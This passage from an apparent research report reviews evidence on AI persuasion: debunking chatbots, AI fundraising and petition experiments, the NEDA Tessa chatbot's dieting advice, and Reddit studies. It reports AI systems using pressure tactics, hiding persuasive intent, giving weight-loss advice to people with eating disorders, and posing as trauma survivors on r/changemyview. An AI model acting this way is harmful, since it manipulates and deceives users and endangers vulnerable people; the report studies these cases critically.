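The study is therefore weak evidence that debunking chatbots harm people's judgement, and somewhat better evidence that they don't improve it. Participants showed no improvement after two sessions with a chatbot that explained its reasoning, though some thought they had improved. The researchers put 27% of participants in a group that grew more confident in the AI over the month, and one member of this group said by week 4 that the AI had taught them to cross-check sources. This part of the analysis needs caution, because the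 paper uses the same quotation from the same participant to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

The researchers also compared conversation styles. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation but better on fake headlines afterwards. This is only a correlation, and it may be due to chance because the researchers examined many styles. It is plausible, though, since answering questions gives people practice that they don't get from being told the answer. A deployer that wants to improve people's lasting judgement as well as correct a belief could test guiding questions against direct answers.

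### The people who resisted

DebunkBot's average results include people who were furious with it. For *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) read the published transcripts of the 2024 study to see how people resisted. Some said only that they had not changed their minds. Others were angry, including one who wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses."

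Many of the objections were about the chatbot itself. Participants called it naive, or said it believed whatever official sources told it. Some argued that liberals program all AI chatbots. People with such views can dismiss a good argument without finding a flaw in it, and more facts from official sources may only confirm their opinion of the chatbot.

Wardle and colleagues warn that these people's beliefs "may have been reinforced", but they did not measure this. An angry message shows that someone disliked the conversation, not that they believed the theory more strongly afterwards.

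An average fall in belief also doesn't rule out a backfire among some participants. If 70 out of 100 people lowered their belief by 20 points and the other 30 raised theirs by 5, the average would still fall by 12.5 points, about the same as in the second DebunkBot experiment.

In 2024, Costello and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much the chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories among people with different combinations of characteristics, such as age, trust in institutions and strength of belief. The estimated reductions ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points, so the chatbot did not backfire on average for any type of participant in the model. But each estimate is an average over similar people, and some of them may have come to believe more strongly.

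*Just the Facts* comes closer to reporting individual reactions. Of the 1,058 people whose explanations Costello and colleagues analysed, 474 had a rating that was "unchanged or higher" after the conversation, but the paper does not separate those whose ratings stayed the same from those whose ratings rose. Even a count of the rises would need a control group for comparison, because some people give a slightly higher number the second time for no particular reason.

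The rating scale also cannot measure some hardening of belief. Many participants in the 2024 study began at 100, the maximum, so their ratings could not rise even if the conversation left them determined to defend the theory in public.

As in the HPV trial, some of the most annoyed people may have left early. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the debunking conversation, compared with three who quit the chat about pets and none who quit the list of facts. Costello and colleagues counted the beliefs of those who quit as unchanged. When they recalculated the results under much more pessimistic assumptions, the debunking conversation still reduced belief more than the chat about pets did, but its advantage over the list of facts became uncertain.

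The evidence makes widespread hardening unlikely among people who agree to take part, but a minority may still harden, and nobody has measured how large it is. Nor has anyone followed the people who lost their tempers to see whether they trusted other chatbots less afterwards, a side effect that also worries Wardle and colleagues. In the first of the experiments that had models argue both sides, debunking conversations slightly raised trust in AI on average, so any loss of trust would also be limited to some participants.

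The risk is probably higher when people have not agreed to a conversation. Costello and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AI accounts could reply to social media users who share conspiracy theories. Those users would be arguing in front of an audience, often including people who agree with them. Backing down there would be more embarrassing than lowering a belief rating in a private survey, so the trials are a poor guide to how they would react.

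## AI that asks for donations and signatures

The vaccine and conspiracy trials mostly measured what people said they intended or believed. When an AI asks for money or a signature, researchers can count what people do. Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body), led two large British studies that did this in 2026. On average, people gave and signed more after talking to an AI, so neither study found an overall backfire. The doubts are about where the money came from and how people felt about giving it.

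### Faster than a champion debater

Before asking anyone for money, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in text conversations about ten questions of British policy. The humans included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament and world championship debaters. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win bonuses of £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, AI moved opinions by about 14 points out of 100, about 6 points more than the debaters did. After practising with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at key moments, the debaters still trailed it by about 4 points.

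The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say and how quickly. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words at a time and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The restriction cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned less from it, but their sense of being understood fell by only about 7 points. This suggests the AI's advantage came more from information than from warmth. The restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

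The AI also beat 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points, even though the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

### The Save the Children test

The same firm, AppcoUK, had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023, so the researchers chose that charity for a contest over real donations. Participants chatted for about ten minutes with one of 18 canvassers or with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had told Claude to persuade only by explaining in concrete terms what a donation achieves. A control group had the usual neutral chat. Everyone then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

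Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the neutral chat (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). Claude persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did, and its donors also gave more.

This is good evidence that AI can raise more money than professionals in a text chat, but it does not show that AI would do so on a doorstep, because the canvassers in the study couldn't use their voices or faces. The stakes were also low. Participants were giving away part of a bonus from the researchers, whereas AppcoUK's earlier work for the charity had brought in an average of about £36.50 per donor. The researchers did not test a slowed-down AI on giving, so it is unclear whether volume explains the donations as it seems to explain the changes of opinion.

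About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 bonus and the same choice. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on giving. The conversations had apparently not created lasting supporters of Save the Children, but there was no clear sign that they had put people off either.

### Signing real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, with a total of 14,779 British adults. For each, the researchers selected eight real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, the treatment of mother pigs and the voting system. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI that tried to get them to sign one of these petitions, or had a neutral chat.

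The researchers counted a signature only if the participant opened the petition's website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind it and submitted the form. Anyone could stop at any point. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in 2025 and by 19.7 points in 2026.

In 2026, the researchers compared eight strategies. The table gives the rise in signing for the top three and the bottom one. The other four raised signing by 16.2 to 20.6 points.

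| Strategy | What the AI tried to do | Rise in signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Use any mixture of the other seven | 23.7 points |
| Planning | Help the person settle when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Escalating commitment | Lead the person step by step from shared values to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotion | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | In between |
| Identity | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | In between |
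| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | In between |
| Impact | Show what one person's action can achieve | In between |
| Information | Give facts and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

### Changing minds without getting signatures

The information strategy was among the best at changing people's opinions of the petition but the worst at getting them to sign it. A charity that tested all eight strategies and kept one that did well on opinion could easily have chosen the one that produced the fewest signatures. It would still have gained 16 points, so this would not be a backfire, but it would have unknowingly missed a better option.

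The same gap between opinion and action appeared when the researchers compared conditions. In 2025, they calculated how far each of 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type moved support for the petition and how far it raised signing. If changing minds led to action, the combinations that moved opinion most should also have raised signing most, but the correlation was 0.05, practically zero. Across the eight strategies in 2026, it was 0.18, also too small to distinguish from zero.

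These correlations are inconclusive because only eight strategies were compared, and a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8 would fit the result. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any relationship hard to detect. But participants' reports of how much they had learned give the finding some support. In both experiments, the conditions in which people reported learning more also tended to change opinion more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but reported learning had no such relationship with signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

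One likely reason is that the AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and raised signing mainly among people who did. Someone who already thinks pigs suffer on factory farms may need a reason to sign today, but doesn't need more facts about pigs. An opponent who moves from "strongly disagree" to "slightly disagree" adds to the measured change in opinion but still won't sign. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the Chinese HPV trial, in which appointments rose even though parents became no more willing to vaccinate.

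The researchers caution that signing a petition costs little, so their results may not carry over to harder choices such as vaccination.

### Better petitions, fewer signatures

In 2023, the petition website Change.org added an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. The tool is a writing aid rather than a conversation partner, but its staggered release allowed a test outside the laboratory. The full version reached the United States, Britain and Canada ten weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used the delay to compare how petitions changed in the three countries with how they changed in Australia.

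The tool made the typical petition about 55 words longer, with a more varied vocabulary. Independent raters found petitions written with access to it clearly more persuasive. But the share of petitions that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points (interval 1.55 to 7.74) relative to the level predicted from the Australian trend. This is a sizeable drop, since only about 28% of all petitions in the data reached ten signatures.

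This comes closer to a real backfire than anything in Hackenburg's experiments, but it is not certain. The researchers had chosen a different main outcome in advance, whether a petition received a comment within 30 days. That share fell by 1.11 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. They also knew only who had access to the tool, not who used it, and estimate that people with access used it for a little over half of their petitions.

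It is unclear why more persuasive petitions would attract fewer signatures. The petitions became more alike, so each may have stood out less. Good writing also predicted success before the tool arrived, but afterwards the link weakened or reversed. Perhaps good writing used to be a sign of a committed author, who would also send the petition to friends and neighbours. A tool can improve the writing without making the author more committed, which would explain the weaker link but not the fall in signatures.

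### New money and diverted money

A charity's total can rise because people give more or because they give less to somebody else. Suppose a charity has a chatbot talk to a group of its supporters, and that we could somehow see everything these people give in a year, with the chatbot and without it:

| Recipient | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charity with the chatbot | £2,000 | £3,000 | +£1,000 |
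| All other charities | £8,000 | £7,400 | −£600 |
| Total | £10,000 | £10,400 | +£400 |

The charity has gained £1,000, of which £400 is new giving and £600 is diverted from other charities. If the chatbot cost £500 to run, the charity's own accounts would show a £500 gain, even though charities as a whole are £100 worse off.

The 2025 petition experiment contains a small example of diversion. Participants could raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking a button repeatedly, and at the end they could move that money to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI were 11.3 percentage points less likely to move it. The money was going to charity either way, so anything extra the organisation kept was money GiveWell did not receive. People who had talked to the AI also gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their own bonus, which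 was new giving, at least within the experiment. Neither this experiment nor the Save the Children test measured whether participants later gave less to other charities.

The best evidence about ordinary giving comes from an experiment with adverts rather than chatbots. In *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, Adena and Hager (2024) worked with Save the Children in Germany. They randomly chose about two-thirds of 7,686 postcodes to receive the charity's Facebook videos for two weeks in November 2017, and tracked donations by postcode until the end of the year. In areas that received the videos, the charity raised about €18 a day more per million inhabitants than the €129 it raised in areas without them.

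Online donations to a group of 23 similar charities fell in the same areas, by between €25 and €59 a day per million inhabitants, depending on the method of analysis. Taken at face value, these estimates mean the other charities lost more than Save the Children gained. But they are very imprecise, and the lower one is compatible with no loss. Adena and Hager also suggest that the videos may have pushed other charities' adverts out of people's Facebook feeds, which a chatbot on a charity's own website would not do.

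*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022), by contrast, found that after a major fundraising appeal, donations to the charity making the appeal rose and did not fall back later. Donations to other charities also rose but then dropped, as if people had brought forward gifts they were already planning. For other charities, this suggests that an appeal mainly changes when donations arrive. The donors had special accounts for charitable giving, so they may be more committed than the average Facebook user.

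AI fundraising could plausibly divert donations from other charities, but the size of this effect is unknown. It probably depends on how similar the charities are, since someone who has just given to one children's charity has an obvious reason to turn down another.

### Pressure

Escalating commitment works by getting small agreements first. A chatbot might ask a woman whether she thinks child poverty is wrong, then whether people who can help should do so, then whether she is the kind of person who helps. When it then asks for £10, refusing feels like contradicting herself. But none of her earlier answers shows that this charity is a good use of £10. This is close to manipulation, because it relies on her wish to seem consistent instead of giving her a reason to donate that she can evaluate.

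Appeals to anticipated regret are harder to judge. A friend might fairly ask a potential donor to consider how she will feel tomorrow, since that is relevant to her decision. But the AI in the petition experiment asked people to imagine regretting inaction. To be fair to a donor, an AI would also need to ask whether she might regret giving money she needs for something else.

The researchers in these experiments also instructed the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade people. They told participants the truth afterwards, but a charity using a chatbot would have little incentive to do the same.

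These tactics do not seem to work much better than gentler ones. Escalating commitment raised signing by 20.6 points, while helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2, so a deployer could drop the pressure and lose very little. The combined strategy did slightly better than either, but it could include pressure, so it is unclear how well a combination without pressure would do.

An AI may pressure people even when its instructions don't tell it to. In the Save the Children test, Claude was told only to explain what donations achieve, yet participants rated it 12.6 points higher than the canvassers on escalating commitment. Claude may have used the tactic unprompted. But it outscored the canvassers on all 14 questions, so people who felt convinced may simply have rated their partner higher on everything.

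### Regret and fatigue

Neither of Hackenburg's studies measured whether people later regretted giving or signing. Older research on human fundraisers suggests that some people would rather not have been asked. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent fundraisers door to door and gave some households a flyer with the exact time of the visit. Households that received the flyer were less likely to open the door, suggesting that some people were avoiding the request. The researchers concluded that many people give because they dislike saying no, and estimated that the visits left households worse off on average.

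DellaVigna and colleagues expect the same from other high-pressure methods, such as telephone campaigns, but less from letters. A chatbot falls somewhere in between. Nobody is at the door and the user can close the window, but a chatbot, unlike a letter, can answer every excuse. The researchers' remedy is to give people an easy way to opt out before the request.

Fatigue can also cost a charity money. Damgaard and Gravert (2018), in *The hidden costs of nudging*, tested email reminders with a Danish charity. All 17,000 people on its mailing list received a request for donations, and a random half received a reminder a week later (Gravert, *The Hidden Costs of Reminders*, Behavioral Scientist). The reminder raised donations by 66%, but it also raised the number of people who left the mailing list by 76%. These people had given within the past year and might well have given again. Taking future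 donations into account, the researchers estimated that the reminder reduced the total gain from the appeal by a third.

In a later experiment with 40,000 people, the charity promised some of them that it would send only one email in the next three months. They unsubscribed less often than the others and donated just as often.

The same thing could happen with signatures. Everyone who signed in the petition experiments agreed to receive emails from the organisation. If some agreed mainly because the AI had talked them into it, they may soon unsubscribe, or think less of the organisation with each email. A count of signatures on the day would still include them as successes.

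### Writing to the wrong person

AI can also tailor an appeal to every kind of donor at almost no cost. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested what happens when a tailored appeal reaches someone it doesn't fit. In two experiments with 1,300 Americans in total, each participant saw six short social media posts for cancer research charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, wrote half of the posts, and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some matched the reader's age, sex, politics and religion, and some matched a different kind of person.

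The AI's posts raised slightly more than the human posts. In the first experiment, where the human writers had academic training in behavioural science, each AI post received an average of 14.2% of the bonus and each human post 12.7%. In the second, where members of the public wrote for people like themselves and could win a prize for the most effective posts, the averages were 13.3% for AI posts and 10.5% for human posts. But the six charities were competing for the same 10-cent bonus, so part of the AI's advantage was money diverted from other charities. If every charity used the same model, much of that advantage could disappear.

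False personalisation had an inconsistent effect on donations. It reduced them in the first experiment, but in the second, falsely personalised posts raised 11.0% of the bonus, almost the same as generic posts (11.1%), while correctly personalised posts raised 13.7%. It more clearly reduced how persuasive people found the AI's posts. In the second experiment, they rated the falsely personalised ones 4.55 out of 7, compared with 4.94 for the generic ones and 4.93 for the correctly personalised ones. Ratings of human posts showed no such drop, possibly because the human writers tailored their posts less noticeably.

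A charity might mix up its records and send a retired, religious conservative an appeal written for his left-wing granddaughter, who lives at the same address. A generic appeal might have interested him, but this one shows him that the charity doesn't know who he is. Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers to use generic text whenever they doubt their data.

Participants did not know which posts an AI had written. Secrecy may not be necessary, though, since Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* reports that AI appeals designed to pass as human did worse than those openly labelled as AI.

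### The fundraisers' reply

Fundraisers can answer most of these worries by pointing to what the money does. In the Save the Children test, a thousand conversations with Claude would have raised about £213 more than a thousand neutral chats, compared with about £66 more for canvassers. A charity that refuses to use AI because some donors may feel pushed gives up the extra money, and children may go without food or medicine as a result. A donor's brief discomfort seems minor by comparison.

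The German adverts also brought in €1.45 for every euro spent, and Adena and Hager expect €2.53 in the long run because new donors often give again. Hackenburg and colleagues say that cheap, skilled persuasion could help small charities compete with rivals that can afford professional fundraisers.

The reply is convincing for new giving, provided the charity counts the donors it loses as well as those it gains. It is weaker for diverted giving, because the other charity would also have done some good with the money. The diversion may have helped if that charity was wasteful, but GiveWell recommends charities based on evidence of how much good they do with each pound. When the AI in the petition experiment persuaded people not to send their money there, it raised more for the organisation behind the petition but may have reduced the good the money did.

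## Tessa, the eating-disorder charity's chatbot

Unlike the AI in the fundraising studies, Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), ended up working against its intended goal. Researchers had built Tessa to help young women worry less about their weight, but in May 2023 it gave users tips on losing weight. The charity took it down within a day of receiving screenshots of the advice.

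### The version that researchers tested

Tessa delivered Body Positive, a programme that challenges the ideal of thinness and the habit of comparing one's body with other people's. The programme consists of an introduction and eight conversations. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tessa asked a question, used an algorithm to sort the user's answer as positive, negative or unsure, and sent a reply that the researchers had written in advance. If a user asked about something outside the script, the chatbot replied that it had no good answer and directed her back to the programme.

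Tessa's prewritten replies could still do harm. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat", and Tessa told her to pat herself on the back. The researchers read transcripts every month for six months, covering about 52,000 user comments in at most 60 hours. They replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording. Tessa's new reply to "Don't eat" thanked the user for thinking about the question, which is better than praise but still doesn't address the user's plan not to eat.

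*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use the chatbot, and the rest went on a waiting list. Six months later, concerns about weight and shape had fallen more in the chatbot group, though the effect was small (0.19 on the Cohen's d scale used for the HPV trial). The chatbot had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or how far the women had adopted the thin ideal.

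In the most encouraging result, women in the chatbot group had about twice the odds of staying free of an eating disorder as women on the waiting list (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Twice the odds can mean a much smaller increase in the number of women who stay well. If 80 out of 100 women on the waiting list stayed well, for example, the ratio implies that about 90 out of 100 would with the chatbot.

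The trial is fairly good evidence that Tessa was better than no help. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist who advises NEDA, told The Hospitalist (2022) that a comparison with a waiting list makes it hard to judge Tessa against other kinds of help. The missing comparison mattered more a year later, when NEDA decided to close a helpline staffed by people.

### The helpline closes

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Nearly 70,000 people used its helpline that year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Demand had more than doubled since before the pandemic, many users were suicidal, and a reply could take 6 to 11 days. On 31 March 2023, NEDA told the helpline's staff that it would wind down the service, "with a transition to Tessa".

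The staff had formally notified NEDA of their new union four days earlier. They accused the charity of retaliation, which it denied. The union filed a charge with the federal labour regulator but later withdrew it, as NLRB's *NEDA* (2023) records.

NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Tessa was never meant to replace the helpline, but visitors looking for someone to talk to would have found only a chatbot. The HPV trials raised the same displacement risk, and it was more serious here because nobody had compared Tessa with the helpline.

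News of the closure drew people to the website to try Tessa. One was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa told her she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and 500 to 1,000 fewer than she burned. The Register's *Eating disorder non-profit NEDA pulls chatbot for bad advice* (2023) reports that Tessa also suggested where to buy skin calipers to measure her body fat.

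Maxwell said Tessa gave her the advice even after she had told it about her eating disorder. A NEDA official publicly called her account "a flat out lie", then apologised and deleted the comments after seeing the screenshots, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who specialises in eating disorders, tried the chatbot and got similar advice. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May.

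### Who knew about the change

Days earlier, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who led Tessa's development, had told reporters that the chatbot could not "go off the rails". This was a fair description of the version she had tested, which could send an unsuitable prewritten reply but could not invent a calorie limit.

Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had since changed the chatbot. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that in 2022 Cass added generative AI, which composes new replies, to its chatbots, including Tessa. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called this a "systems upgrade" with an improved question-and-answer feature. Tessa could now answer questions it would previously have deflected.

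Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said nobody had told NEDA about it and the charity would not have approved it. Both could be right if the contract let Cass upgrade its software without notice. Even after the withdrawal, Thompson described Tessa as a closed system with preprogrammed answers, which suggests she did not know about the change.

Two earlier complaints complicate her account. In October 2022, NEDA passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity. In them, Tessa urged her to choose healthy snacks such as fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Rauws said this text came from the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team wrote it. If she is right, somebody had altered the script as well, and the complaint was an early sign that the public was no longer using the chatbot tested in the trial.

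Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature in early 2023. Thompson did not know which incident he meant. Even if the incident happened, NEDA may not have realised that software had written the answer.

No published investigation seems to have settled the dispute. *From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025) accepts NEDA's account but relies on press reports from 2023. There is also still confusion about the technology. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (Linardon, 2026) calls the chatbot that NEDA withdrew "rule-based", which usually means scripted.

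### Why ordinary diet advice was harmful

Doctors consider losing 1 to 2 pounds a week generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but it can be dangerous for someone with anorexia. She may already be badly underweight, and a weight-loss target can reinforce her illness. If a woman has spent months learning to eat without counting calories and an eating-disorder charity's chatbot tells her to stay under 2,000 a day, she again has a limit to follow, and it appears to have expert approval.

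Conason made a similar point in Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023). She said that many people visit NEDA's website when they are only starting to think about changing, and that advice like Tessa's gives them "the green light" to keep restricting their food.

Rauws said that the feature drew only on authoritative sources and that Tessa had recommended consulting a healthcare provider about losing weight. These safeguards didn't prevent the problem, because sound guidance for the general public often includes weight-loss advice, which can be wrong for someone with an eating disorder. The accuracy instruction that worked well against conspiracy theories would probably not have prevented it either, because the advice was not false.

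Winecoff and Klyman interviewed 15 specialists, including Fitzsimmons-Craft and Maxwell, about the risks of generative AI for people vulnerable to eating disorders. Generalised health advice is the first of the seven risks they list. They also point out that an early version of an industry safety test covered encouraging eating disorders but explicitly left out dieting advice. A chatbot could have passed that part of the test while giving people the dieting advice that Tessa gave Maxwell.

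General-purpose chatbots have a similar weakness. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) found that some models answered most risky requests about eating disorders with unsafe advice, and that none was consistently safe. "Food noise" here means supportive-sounding text that keeps a person preoccupied with calories, portions and strict food rules. According to Linardon, up to 60% of the replies in the study were food noise, and the problem was worst when the simulated user showed signs of an eating disorder.

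This matters for health campaigns that aren't about eating disorders. An estimated 9% of Americans have an eating disorder at some point in their lives, so a public chatbot that encourages people to eat less sugar or lose weight will talk to some of them. As with the messages about student drinking, a good average result could hide the harm to these people.

### How many people were harmed

Nobody knows how often Tessa gave unhealthy advice. The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) gives Cass's own count, which found such advice in about 25 of the 25,000 messages exchanged over Tessa's last weekend. That is 0.1% of messages, but the share of conversations could be much higher. If a typical conversation had 50 messages, there were 500 conversations, and as many as 5% of them could have included unhealthy advice. But many users that weekend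 were testing Tessa with questions about weight loss, so the figure may overstate what happened in a normal week.

Thompson said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaining to NEDA. This is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's screenshots. Even if true, the lack of complaints would be weak evidence of safety, because a person with an eating disorder may welcome a calorie limit. The people who objected publicly were mostly specialists and campaigners, who knew what was wrong with the advice.

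Tessa's failure after its public release is well documented, but no study followed the people who received the diet advice or compared them with a control group, so any backfire went unmeasured. Tessa did try to change beliefs about thinness, but it mainly offered support to people who had come looking for it, so the case reveals little about how reluctant people react to persuasion.

Withdrawing Tessa may also have had a downside, since the original programme probably helped some users. In WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023), Fitzsimmons-Craft said the scandal could overshadow people who cannot get other care and might benefit from chatbots.

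### A trial of a different chatbot

After the withdrawal, Thompson told The Register that the trial of 700 people had proved Tessa "helpful and safe". But Tessa had changed since the trial and had been deployed in a different setting.

| | What the researchers tested | What NEDA's website offered in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | People wrote them in advance | Generative AI composed some of them |
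| Users | Women at high risk who did not have an eating disorder | Some users said they had an eating disorder |
| Checks | Researchers read the transcripts every month | Cass corrected faults that users reported |
| Alternative | A waiting list | A helpline that was closing |

The change of users could have caused trouble even without the change of software, which gets most of the attention. The researchers had referred women who already had an eating disorder to other help. Reports conflict on whether NEDA meant to do the same. The Wall Street Journal reported that NEDA offered Tessa only to visitors at risk, but Fitzsimmons-Craft had told The Hospitalist that it would also be available to people who screened positive for a disorder. Even a prewritten reply could be badly suited to people with a disorder, as the original script's praise for not eating shows.

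In a paper published a month before NEDA launched Tessa, Chan and colleagues advised reviewing transcripts regularly even after a programme was finished, because any change might introduce new faults. They had already seen this happen. When a user wrote that negative conversations were "only hurting myself", her message triggered a crisis response in Cass's general software, and Tessa asked her whether she was suicidal. A supplier that runs many chatbots on the same software can alter all of them at once, including one that researchers have carefully tested.

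Changing the model behind a chatbot can greatly change how often it gives harmful replies. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, put the same risky prompts about eating disorders to three successive OpenAI models. GPT-5 gave harmful replies 18% of the time, GPT-5.1 58% and GPT-5.2 54%. Several of the researchers work for a company that makes a rival mental health chatbot, which did better than all three, but this gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate the differences between OpenAI's models. If a charity had tested its chatbot on GPT-5 and then updated the model, its rate of harmful replies could have tripled, so it would need to test again.

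None of this means that a chatbot for this audience has to follow a script. Linardon describes a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot for mental health support, in adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Over eight weeks, Therabot reduced weight concerns compared with a waiting list. That result has the same limitation as Tessa's, and it supports Therabot rather than generative chatbots in general.

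Fitzsimmons-Craft is now leading a trial testing whether Wysa, another company's chatbot, can help prevent eating disorders in Americans aged 13 to 17, according to the trial directory Power. Tessa's trial involved different software and adult women, so its results could not show whether Wysa would help this age group.

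## Two AI experiments on Reddit and the effect on trust

People who used Tessa knew it was a chatbot and had come to the charity's website themselves. In two field experiments on Reddit, researchers used AI with people who had not sought it out. Reddit is a discussion website made up of forums called subreddits, each with its own moderators. The researchers asked moderators and users for permission in the first experiment but asked neither in the second, and the discovery caused a scandal.

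### Chatbots for people who post abuse

*Taming Toxic Talk* tested whether a chatbot could get people to post fewer toxic comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to drive others out of a discussion. The researchers approached the moderators of 58 subreddits, and seven subreddits agreed to take part. The smallest had 464,000 members and the largest 37 million.

Between August 2023 and April 2024, the researchers looked for users whose comments had just been removed and were also rated as probably toxic by an automated classifier. They invited these users through the moderators' message system to talk to a chatbot that "helps people to talk about their actions on the Internet". They offered no payment.

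Of about 7,400 people invited, 893 (12%) agreed. That is far more than the 1.7% who replied to the campaign texts Tadepalli describes. However, the Reddit users had a reason to respond, since the moderators had just deleted something they wrote.

The researchers randomly assigned users who agreed to take part either to talk with a chatbot or to join a control group, which heard nothing more. The chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4. In the first wave, the chatbots asked users why they had written the removed comment and tried to show them what was wrong with it. One version told stories to make the point, another appealed to the subreddit's rules, and a third had no particular style. Many users found these chatbots condescending. In the second wave, the chatbots were more casual and began with a broader question, such as what makes an online conversation productive or whether the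 user had done anything online they were not proud of.

Conversations went much better in the second wave. The share that included hostility fell from 29% to 11%, and the share in which users reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. But the invitation had also changed. The first mentioned the removed comment, and 20% of people accepted it. The second was vaguer, and 9% accepted. So some of the improvement may have come from a more agreeable group of users rather than from better chatbots.

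### Thoughtful conversations, unchanged behaviour

Some users opened up to the chatbot. One said they felt unloved and lonely, and that rejection online made it easy to lash out. Another called the conversation "cathartic" and promised to spread less toxicity. Others were less impressed, including one who asked whether the chatbot's real purpose was "to piss me off".

To measure behavior, the researchers then compared each user's comments in the four weeks before the removal with those in the four weeks after it. They also recorded whether moderators removed any more of the user's comments and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group on any of these measures.

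Users may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, or they may have been sincere but unable to change a habit, since many already knew their comments were toxic. The researchers find a third explanation compelling. The people who promised to improve may have been those who seldom offended anyway, since users who had been more toxic before the study tended to have more hostile conversations. Four weeks is too short to show an improvement in someone who posts one abusive comment a year.

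As with DebunkBot, the average could hide a backfire among some users. The researchers found no sign that people who had hostile conversations behaved worse afterwards than those who did not. This is mildly reassuring, but with at most about 120 hostile conversations, they could have missed a small effect. The study also followed only people who had agreed to take part. Some of the 6,500 who ignored or refused the invitation may have resented it, and the experiment could not show whether the invitation changed how they behaved.

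### Secret comments on r/changemyview

The second experiment took place on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used more than 30 accounts to post AI-written comments there without telling anyone.

The moderators later released the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses 1,532 of them. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose the best in a tournament. The account posted the winner after a random delay, presumably to look human.

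The researchers tested three kinds of reply. One was generic. Another was tailored to the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the user's earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed a personal, professional or demographic identity. 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* that the AI posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

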